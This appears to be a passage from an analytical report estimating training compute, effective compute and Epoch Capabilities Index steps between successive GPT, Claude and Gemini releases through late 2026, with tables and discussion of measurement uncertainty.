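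The hardware supports OpenAI's claim. A Grace Blackwell GPU, the type used for Astra, performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. 100,000 of them have between 2.5 and 6 times the computing power that Epoch's range implies for GPT-4.5. Astra could have used fewer total operations than GPT-4.5 only if its training run was much shorter or its chips were idle much more of the time.

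This is a return to larger runs, but not to a hundredfold increase per generation. Two steps of 100× from GPT-4 would have put GPT-6 at about 2e29 FLOP, which would take 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs almost 90 years at 30% utilisation. The illustrative cases in the previous section, from 2.9e26 to 3.9e27 FLOP, are 14 to 190 times GPT-4's compute. If the true figure is in that range, OpenAI raised the version number by two for roughly the compute increase that used to come with one, and possibly much less. The name may also have been chosen late, as *GPT 6*, the unofficial tracker, quotes a report that OpenAI had not yet decided whether to call the model GPT-6 or GPT-5.7.

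It is less clear whether pre-training itself grew. Transformer describes Epoch's researchers as expecting GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which is a stronger claim than expecting it to use more compute in total. OpenAI has not published how it divided Astra's compute between the stages, and a company could set a record for total compute by spending most of the increase on reinforcement learning. Josh You also expected no pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027, and nothing OpenAI has disclosed about Astra shows whether he was right.

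The next step may be limited by hardware again. Nvidia's chief executive says there are plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for whatever follows, PC Gamer reports. If OpenAI used all of them for a run as long as Astra's, with the same kind of chip and the same efficiency, compute would rise about fourfold.

### Claude and Gemini

Neither Anthropic nor Google has a series as easy to follow as GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch's list from mid-2025 has the following estimates.

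| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6e25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 | Training cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0e25 | Comparison with other models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | Comparison with other models |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0e25 | Benchmark scores and hardware |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6e25 | Benchmark scores |
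| Gemini 2.0 Pro | No figure | Probably above 1e25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No figure | Probably above 1e25 |

Most of the estimated compute steps between Claude models are too small to be reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is estimated at 2.3 times the compute of Claude 3 Opus, which is about the average error of the benchmark method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is estimated slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude Sonnet 4 at 1.5 times Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The step also depends on which pair is compared, because Anthropic sells models in several sizes under one version number, with Opus larger than Sonnet. The estimate rises about ninefold between the two large models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, which is almost one order of magnitude, compared with about two for an old GPT generation.

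Epoch marks its compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. It assumed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about as much training compute as GPT-4 and that Anthropic scaled up from there for Claude Sonnet 4. From this it inferred that the larger Opus 4 probably used between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP. If Opus 4 was at the low end of that range, it used hardly more compute than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

After the newsletter Interconnects published its article *GPT-4.5*, Anthropic told the newsletter that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model. According to the article, Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger, and an earlier correction from the company had pointed to about ten times the compute. Ten times Epoch's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 3.4e26 FLOP, which is above the range for Claude Opus 4. Either Anthropic was talking about a later model or Epoch's estimate for Opus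 4 is too low.

Epoch's list has no figure for any Claude model after Opus 4, including the versions that competed with GPT-6 Astra. The known figures for that period cover the whole company. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, an annualized increase of roughly ninetyfold. The spending includes the cost of serving customers, which can grow greatly without any single training run getting larger.

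Only one Gemini step can be calculated from the list. Gemini 1.5 Pro's estimated compute is about a third of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's. If the estimates are right, Google replaced its largest model with one that took less compute, more than a year before OpenAI did the same. However, Ultra was the largest size in its generation and Pro was a middle size, so this doesn't show that Google had cut compute for models of the same size.

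Epoch gives only a lower limit of 1e25 FLOP for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. Instead of inferring a figure from benchmarks, it assumed only that Google had started from something at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro and had enough chips to exceed that limit. A lower limit isn't enough to calculate a ratio, so the size of the compute step from Gemini 1.5 to 2.0 or 2.5 is unknown.

### Several releases from one base model

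Some successive releases differ very little in compute because they share a base model and differ only in post-training. In the clearest public case, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by post-training an earlier release, V3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) therefore counts the two as one model, though it notes that some post-trained variants "could be significant in their own right".

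OpenAI probably did the same with its first reasoning models. Epoch presumes that the company built o1 and related models on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. If so, o1 used at most 1.3 times the training compute of GPT-4o. Yet o1 was among the models that introduced the reasoning techniques described above, so a step that looks negligible in FLOP can include a major change in how a model works.

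The compute estimates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are nearly identical. The two models could share a base model or come from separate training runs of similar size, and the estimates are too rough to distinguish between these explanations.

More often, outsiders have to rely on what the developer chooses to mention. In the interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman described a forthcoming model codenamed Spud as "a new base" and "a new pre-train" that brought together about two years of research. The *GPT 6* tracker identifies Spud as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later that month. OpenAI's EU filing declares that GPT-5.5 is not a modification of an earlier model, which fits Brockman's description. Brockman also said that the first release from Spud would be "an early version of what we have coming", so OpenAI evidently planned to build more on it.

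GPT-5.6 Sol may have been one of those later versions. The missing filing described earlier and the timing both make this plausible. OpenAI released Sol 64 days after GPT-5.5, and a large pre-training run alone usually takes 90 days or more. The short interval is not proof, because OpenAI could have started another run before it finished GPT-5.5.

Astra very probably had its own base model. OpenAI writes in the system card that its improvements to Astra's alignment included changes to the composition of the pre-training data, and a developer can't change that data without doing more pre-training. Together with the declaration in Astra's EU filing, this makes a shared base with GPT-5.5 unlikely. If Sol did reuse GPT-5.5's base, OpenAI's three flagship releases between April and September 2026 came from two pre-training runs. In that case, the compute step from GPT-5.5 to Sol was small, and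 the step from Sol to Astra was potentially much larger.

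## From raw compute to effective compute

OpenAI made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 while using less training compute, so a model's capability depends on methods and data as well as the number of operations used to train it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* illustrates this with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI published in 2025. It took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

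Effective compute, which some developers have used to decide when a model needs new safety tests, puts both sources of improvement on one scale:

E = C × A

C is training compute in FLOP and A is the gain in efficiency since a reference date. If A is 5, a developer needs only a fifth of the compute that the methods of the reference date would have required for the same performance. The reference date is arbitrary, so only the ratio between two models means anything. If methods improve by a factor of g each year and two models are t years apart, the step between them is:

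E₂/E₁ = (C₂/C₁) × gᵗ

Researchers can't observe A directly, so they estimate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone and attribute the remaining improvement to efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that extra inputs don't explain. Any error in the compute estimates or test scores therefore causes an error in the estimate of A.

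### Fitting the gain from scaling laws

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 conference paper that adapted a method from computer vision. It starts with a scaling law:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The constants a, b, α and β are fitted to data.

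This law describes one fixed set of methods. To allow for better methods, the researchers multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. A 2020 model might count as having three times its actual number of training tokens by the standards of 2015. Because compute is about 6ND, the two growth rates add up:

A = e^((n + d)t)

Here n and d are the yearly growth rates of these "effective" parameters and tokens, and t is the number of years since the reference date.

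Ho and colleagues fitted the constants to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's loss on three standard text datasets. They tried around 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year that is usually rounded to 3×. The 90% interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, or 64× to 1.5× a year.

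The central estimate also depends on the version of the paper. In the preprint of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the preferred equation gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year, while the conference version gives 6.1 months, or 3.9× a year. Over four years, effective compute would grow about 50× at the preprint's rate and about 230× at the conference version's.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total efficiency gain of around 22,000×, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. But no two models in the data show an efficiency gain that large, or even one of 10,000×.

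Parker Whitfill raises a more serious objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The fit treats all developers at a given date as equally efficient, although some have better methods than others. If the developers with better methods also use the most data, the fit will credit data with gains that came from methods, and so understate A. Whitfill suspects that the fit instead overstates A, because its estimated benefit from extra data is far smaller than in experiments that hold methods fixed. As a first pass, he estimates that the rate of progress could be overstated by a factor of nine. The halving time would then be about six years instead of eight months, which is equivalent to progress of only 1.1× a year.

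### Fitting the gain from benchmark scores

Developers rarely publish comparable loss figures for current commercial models, but their benchmark scores are available. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then related that score to training compute:

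capability = k × ln(C) + b

The slope k is the capability gained from extra compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta models, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. Within each family, Meta trained models of different sizes with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168.

Once k is known, each model's score and compute give its b. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year, which is the source of the 6× estimate.

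The estimate is very sensitive to k, because k is in the exponent. The slope from Llama 2 gives 4× a year, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. The conversion from compute to capability is based on only twelve models, four per family, all from one company, which is weak evidence for calculations about OpenAI or Anthropic.

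### Why the published rates differ

The estimates of 3× and 6× a year are compatible, given how uncertain both are. The 3× is based on how well models predict text, so it reflects only pre-training, while the 6× is based on the benchmark scores of finished models, which also benefit from post-training.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but they only weakly confirm each other because they are for different quantities. The 8-month estimate is the text-prediction fit described above, the 6-month estimate is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "maybe ~4x/year", and the 7½-month estimate is based on the falling price of using open models.

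The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 2× to 6× a year. Epoch AI's survey of the literature on pre-training found estimates from about 1.1× to 300×. The survey's author guesses 10× a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, but admits that his guess might change from day to day.

The highest rates usually describe catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach an old level of capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates this by tracking the compute needed to reach each of a series of capability levels over time. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gave the 60× in the title. For the coming year, the author expects about 20×, with an 80%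 interval of 2× to 200×.

Frontier progress is the gain in capability that better methods give a developer already at the frontier. If better methods cut the compute required by the same factor at every level of capability, catch-up and frontier progress would happen at the same rate. In practice, catching up is easier, because a developer can distil a stronger model into a small one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model distilled from BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to distil, unless it has one it never released.

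Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* think the catch-up figure is too high, because later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks and more of them are reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer. Either way, the frontier rate is the right one for estimating the gap between two successive frontier models.

### Gains that grow with scale

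GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart. If training efficiency had improved 10× a year, the newer model's training would have been about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are. One possible explanation is better data, which the newsletter suggests accounts for much of the gain. Another is that some methods save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

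Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by retraining small models with older methods. They started with a modern transformer, the network design that GPT models use, and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, multiplied to a predicted total of 21.7×, but the measured total was only 7.9×. Even with other researchers' estimates for better data, better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs, the total at small scale was about 76×, compared with the 22,000× implied by the 2024 trend.

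They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and found that the transformer's advantage grew. Matching its performance took an LSTM 7.9 times as much compute at a modest level of loss and 29 times as much at a more demanding one. At the typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP, the researchers extrapolated the following gains:

- 352× from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
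- 3.7× from "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 recipe that increases model size and training data in equal proportion, where the earlier recipe had favoured size
- 2.6× from all the improvements that don't depend on scale

Together these come to 3,360×, within a factor of 6.5 of the 2024 estimate. About 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. On this account, the past decade's efficiency trend came mostly from developers using two ideas at ever larger scale, and less from new ideas.

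The exact multipliers are doubtful because they come from extrapolating far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs all used less than 1e17 FLOP. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is more secure because it appeared within the experiments themselves.

If it holds, A is not one number that applies to every model of a given date. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year and never changes the method. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency would grow by about 63% a year if the reference is an LSTM, but would stay constant at 2× if the reference is an ordinary transformer.

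*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore rejects the simple product of C and A and offers an extreme alternative, which in this report's notation is E = min(A, C) × C. Under this formula, better methods help only up to the amount of compute available to exploit them. With C at 3 and A at 10, in matching units, doubling A changes nothing, while doubling C quadruples E. The paper adds that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were scaling up anyway, and that they might have found methods better suited to small runs if compute had stopped growing.

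### Post-training as equivalent compute

Neither the 2024 fit nor the LSTM experiments include reinforcement learning. Researchers can put a single innovation of this kind on the same scale by estimating its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement without it.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* works backwards from benchmark scores, as in Epoch's compute estimates, to find how much pre-training compute an ordinary GPT model would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It then divides that figure by GPT-4o's compute to get the gain. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the gain was about 9×. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the results ranged from 1× to 100×, with 10× as a central figure. The rough tenfold saving in pre-training mentioned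 earlier comes from this paper.

Only part of that gain comes from training. Epoch assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and compared the newer model's scores with extended thinking on and off. Training and the extra thinking contributed roughly equally, so each was worth perhaps 3×. Extended thinking made the model produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens per answer, and the user pays for them every time. An effective-compute figure that includes the full 10× therefore mixes a one-time saving in training with a recurring cost.

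The gain from reasoning also depends on the task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on a mathematics test as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. A model can therefore be far ahead of its predecessor in effective compute for mathematics but level with it for editing prose.

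### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of 10⁵ to 10⁶ between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It uses training compute figures of 1.9e21 FLOP for GPT-2, nearly twice the rounded figure in the previous section, and 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4. The ratio is about 11,000, which the paper rounds to 10,000. Four years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year would multiply this by 3⁴, or about 80, for a total of 800,000×.

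The paper lowers the 80× gain to between 5× and 50× for two reasons. First, GPT-3 seems to have had no major improvements in method over GPT-2. Second, OpenAI reportedly finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so ideas that arrived in those months couldn't have improved the training. Counting the three and a half years from GPT-2's release in February 2019 to August 2022, instead of four years, lowers the gain from 80× to 47×. Multiplying the reduced range by the increase in raw compute gives 50,000× to 500,000×, so the published 10⁵ to 10⁶ is about twice as high as the paper's inputs imply.

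The scale experiments allow a rough check on the paper's range. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the 352× gain from abandoning LSTMs doesn't apply to this pair. The study's remaining gains, 3.7× and 2.6×, multiply to about 10×. Including its upper estimate of 3× for data and 1.7× for tokenizers brings the total to nearly 50×, which is close to the paper's range. However, this total relies on gains calculated for much smaller training runs than GPT-4's.

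*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* then adds post-training enhancements, using Anthropic's estimate of 3× a year. Over the 2.75 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, this comes to about 20×, which brings the total close to ten million. This factor is the weakest part of the calculation because it relies on one company's informal judgement and includes better prompting and tools, which change how people use a model rather than how the developer trained it.

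### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

By Epoch's estimates, raw compute grew only 2.4× between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released 2.4 years apart. The increase in effective compute therefore depends almost entirely on the efficiency rate. The table shows how that increase changes with the rate, the dates and the treatment of reasoning.

| Efficiency rate | Period counted | Extra factor for reasoning | Effective compute step |
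|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 2.4 years, release to release | None | about 33× |
| 6× a year | 2.4 years, release to release | None | about 180× |
| 3× a year | 3 years, from the end of GPT-4's training | None | about 64× |
| 6× a year | 3 years, from the end of GPT-4's training | None | about 510× |
| 3× a year | 2.4 years, release to release | 10× | about 330× |
| 6× a year | 2.4 years, release to release | 10× | about 1,800× |

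The three-year rows run from August 2022, when OpenAI reportedly finished training GPT-4, to GPT-5's release. The date GPT-5 finished training is not public, so these rows use its release date instead, which makes their values somewhat too high. If OpenAI also held GPT-5 back for seven months after training, the interval would return to 2.4 years.

The last row counts some of the benefit of reasoning twice. The 6× rate comes from the scores of finished models, and every model that advanced the frontier in that data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The 3× rate measures only pre-training, so adding a factor for reasoning makes sense there, though the full 10× includes the effect of longer thinking.

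The 330× row has a less obvious overlap, because it counts post-training both as compute and as a gain in efficiency. Epoch's estimate of 5e25 FLOP for GPT-5 already includes post-training, but the 10× multiplier applies only to the compute of the model before reasoning training. Using GPT-5's pre-training compute alone, which the earlier calculation put at 1.7e25 to 4.5e25 FLOP, reduces the 330× to between 110× and 300×.

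All of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the rate. The step is 2.4× at the low end of the 1× to 50× range and about 29,000× at the high end. The catch-up rate of 60× would give a step of 44,000×, which is more than the increase in raw compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

GPT-2 to GPT-4 was two generations, so an increase of 10⁵ to 10⁶ averages about 300× to 1,000× per generation. The central figures in the first four rows of the table range from 33× to 510×. GPT-5's gain in effective compute may have been close to that of a traditional generation or a good deal less, but it was almost certainly larger than the 2.4× increase in raw compute.

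### Applying an average to one pair of models

An annual rate averages many models over several years, and Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that their method gives no reliable information about shorter periods. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came out 69 days apart. At 3× a year, methods would have improved 1.2× in that time, and at 6× a year, 1.4×. But efficiency improves unevenly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that frontier companies often find multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and once in a while 10×. If OpenAI found a 10× improvement in time for Astra, an estimate based on the annual rate would leave out nearly all of it.

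GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show how large the error can be. OpenAI released them a little over five months apart, and a rate of 6× a year gives a gain of 2.2× over that time. GPT-5 used 0.1 to 0.8 times as much raw compute, so the formula puts its effective compute at about 0.2 to 1.8 times GPT-4.5's. The benchmark scores suggest a much larger increase. On the 2025 capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. At their average slope, that gap of 0.56 corresponds to e^(0.56/0.168), or about 28 times the effective compute. Reasoning training, with a gain of roughly 10×, could explain much of the discrepancy.

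Calculating effective compute directly from two models' scores avoids the problem of averages but is circular, like inferring raw compute from benchmarks, because the result is a capability gap expressed in units of compute. For GPT-4 and GPT-5, this calculation gives about 520×, with a range of 190× to 6,300× depending on which Llama family the slope comes from.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because the formula assigns the same A to any two models released on the same day. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that developers' private methods account for up to a 61-fold difference in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by only 7.5× over the period the paper covers. The industry-wide rate can therefore be badly wrong for a step from a GPT model to a Claude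 model.

Private methods also limit what outsiders can learn by watching hardware. A satellite image can show a new data centre, but a developer can become ten times more efficient between releases without new chips, and outsiders can't see the change until someone tests a model that benefits from it. The developer may not anticipate the improvement either, because developers usually try out ideas in small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable at that size. It could even make a small model worse and a large one better, and the developer would discover this only after paying for a large run.

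## How large the capability steps are

Estimates of effective compute often start from test scores, so it is simpler to compare the scores themselves. But no single test stays useful for long. GPT-4, released three and a half years before GPT-6 Astra, would score near zero on a test hard enough to challenge Astra, and Astra would get almost everything right on the tests of 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many tests of different difficulty.

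### How the index puts models on one scale

The ECI uses the method that Ho and colleagues developed for combining benchmarks. Each model has one capability value, M. Each benchmark has a difficulty, B, and a slope, s, which is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(M − B)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. Models with capabilities of 155, 165 and 170 would score 73%, 95% and 98%. Going from 150 to 155 raises the score by 23 percentage points, but going from 165 to 170 raises it by only 3.

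Software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Even if GPT-4 took only old tests and Astra only new ones, the fit can compare them, because models released in between took some of both and their scores indicate how much harder the new tests are. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score. The raw values have no natural unit, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A 10-point gap is therefore half the distance between those two models.

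Epoch fits all the scores together, so new data can change the scores of old models, and scores are only comparable within one edition of the index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in the data of 1 September 2026 and 162 in a comparison that Epoch published two weeks later. Subtracting the first figure from Astra's 166 would give a step of about 5 points instead of 4.

Epoch describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of a point, as they do for IQ. The objection is right, because the formula above defines which gains count as equal, and a different curve could stretch one part of the scale and compress another. The order of the models would probably change little, but a claim that a step in 2026 was as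 large as one in 2023 depends on the choice of curve.

The test results are also imperfect, because developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks and choose which scores to publish. Epoch tries to limit selective reporting by running some tests itself and by collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish low scores as well as high ones.

### What the Bayesian revision changed

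For the September edition, Epoch measured uncertainty by refitting the index to 500 randomly resampled versions of the data (bootstrap samples). This gives each model a 90% interval, but comparing two models' intervals is a poor way to judge the difference between them. GPT-5.5's interval was 156.4 to 161.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 158.7 to 164.4. If their errors were independent, the step between them would be 2.4 points, give or take 3.8. But the errors are partly shared. If the estimated difficulty of a test that both models took is wrong, both scores move in the same direction and the gap hardly changes.

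On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI published a Bayesian version of the index, which it says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian model starts with assumptions about which values are plausible and updates them with the data. It produces many sets of values for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, and more plausible values appear more often. To compare two releases, a researcher can subtract one model's capability from the other's within each set. The spread of these differences shows how uncertain the size of the step is, and the share of sets in which the newer model is ahead is the probability that it is better.

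Better statistics can't make an easy test informative, though. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, uses a toy version of the index to calculate how precisely one score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, determines a model's ECI. A score of 50% determines it to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within 4 points, which is as large as the step from Sol to Astra.

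### Steps between flagship releases

The scores in this table come from the edition that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, before the Bayesian revision. The table leaves out OpenAI's o-series, Codex and "Pro" models. The two models that define the scale have no interval.

| Release | Date | ECI | 90% interval | Step | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | | |
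| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | +2.6 | 426 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 | +8.8 | 290 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed | +12.4 | 161 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | −0.4 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 153.3 | 151.7–155.1 | +3.7 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 156.5 | 154.6–158.4 | +3.2 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 | +2.2 | 49 |
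| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 | +2.4 | 77 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed | +3.5 | 112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 141.8 | 139.7–143.1 | +11.8 | 249 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 | 140.9–144.5 | +1.2 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 144.4 | 142.3–146.2 | +1.4 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 | +5.5 | 111 |
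| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | +5.0 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 | +1.0 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | +1.8 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | +4.8 | 12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 May 2024 | 127.2 | 122.6–129.4 | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 Feb 2025 | 135.6 | 132.1–137.3 | +8.5 | 267 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | +9.0 | 54 |
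| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | +8.4 | 232 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 154.6 | 152.5–157.1 | +1.6 | 93 |

Many of the recent steps are too small for us to be sure they are real. The gains from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 and from 4.7 to 4.8 could be noise, and GPT-5.1 showed no detectable improvement over GPT-5 on the index. The steps from Opus 4.1 to 4.5 and from 4.5 to 4.6 were at least 5 points each and are almost certainly real.

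Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much scores rise. Anthropic gained 11.8 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then only 1.2 with Claude Opus 4. Some updates that kept the same version number brought larger gains than the move to Opus 4. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.3 points higher than the one it replaced, and the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5.5 points higher than the May version.

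GPT-6 Astra came out two days after Epoch downloaded this data, so its score comes from a later edition. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra. The step from Sol to Astra was about 4 points, though rounding means it could be anywhere from 3 to 5. It took eight weeks, counting as Epoch does from Sol's public release on 9 July rather than its limited preview on 26 June. Fable 5.1's score is about 1.5 points above Fable 5's in the table, but this difference is not a reliable measure of the step because the two scores come from different editions, and Sol's score rose by almost a point between them.

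For the releases of late 2026, the ranking of the models is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models topped the ECI in mid-November, so any Gemini 4 model that Epoch had scored by then was behind both. When Epoch tried the two leaders on its own work, neither met the standard it expects of its employees, so a high ECI means good test results but not necessarily good work.

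Only individual benchmarks show the size of these last steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and by 9 points on a test of scientific work. On the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Gemini 4 Carbon, one of several Gemini 4 models, scored 61.2%. These percentages can't be converted into ECI points without each benchmark's difficulty and slope.

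Comparisons between companies need even more care. IBTimes UK notes that GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Agents' Last Exam covers all 122 tasks, while Fable 5.2's covers only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks where a fallback model had stepped in. Scores also depend on how much thinking a user pays for. Fable 5.2 leads a rival index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis at its maximum setting, but thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that the top models tie at 62 one setting lower.

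### Step size and the rate of progress

GPT-4 to GPT-5 was a step of about 24 points in 29 months, or about 10 points a year. GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was a step of only about 4 points, but it took eight weeks, which is about 26 points a year. The second rate is very rough, because a rounding error of one point in either direction would move it to 20 or 33. Even 20 points a year is about twice the earlier rate, so the smaller step is not a sign of a slowdown.

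The size of a step is the rate of progress multiplied by the time between releases, so steps shrink when the interval falls faster than the rate rises. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At 6 points a year, a developer that released a model every 14 months, the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, would gain 7 points per release. At 14 points a year, with 11 weeks between releases, it would gain only about 3 points per release, despite the faster progress.

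GPT-6 Astra fits the newer trend well. The trend value on its release date was 165.3, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra scored 166 in the later edition. At the trend's average pace, scores would rise by about 3 points in the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

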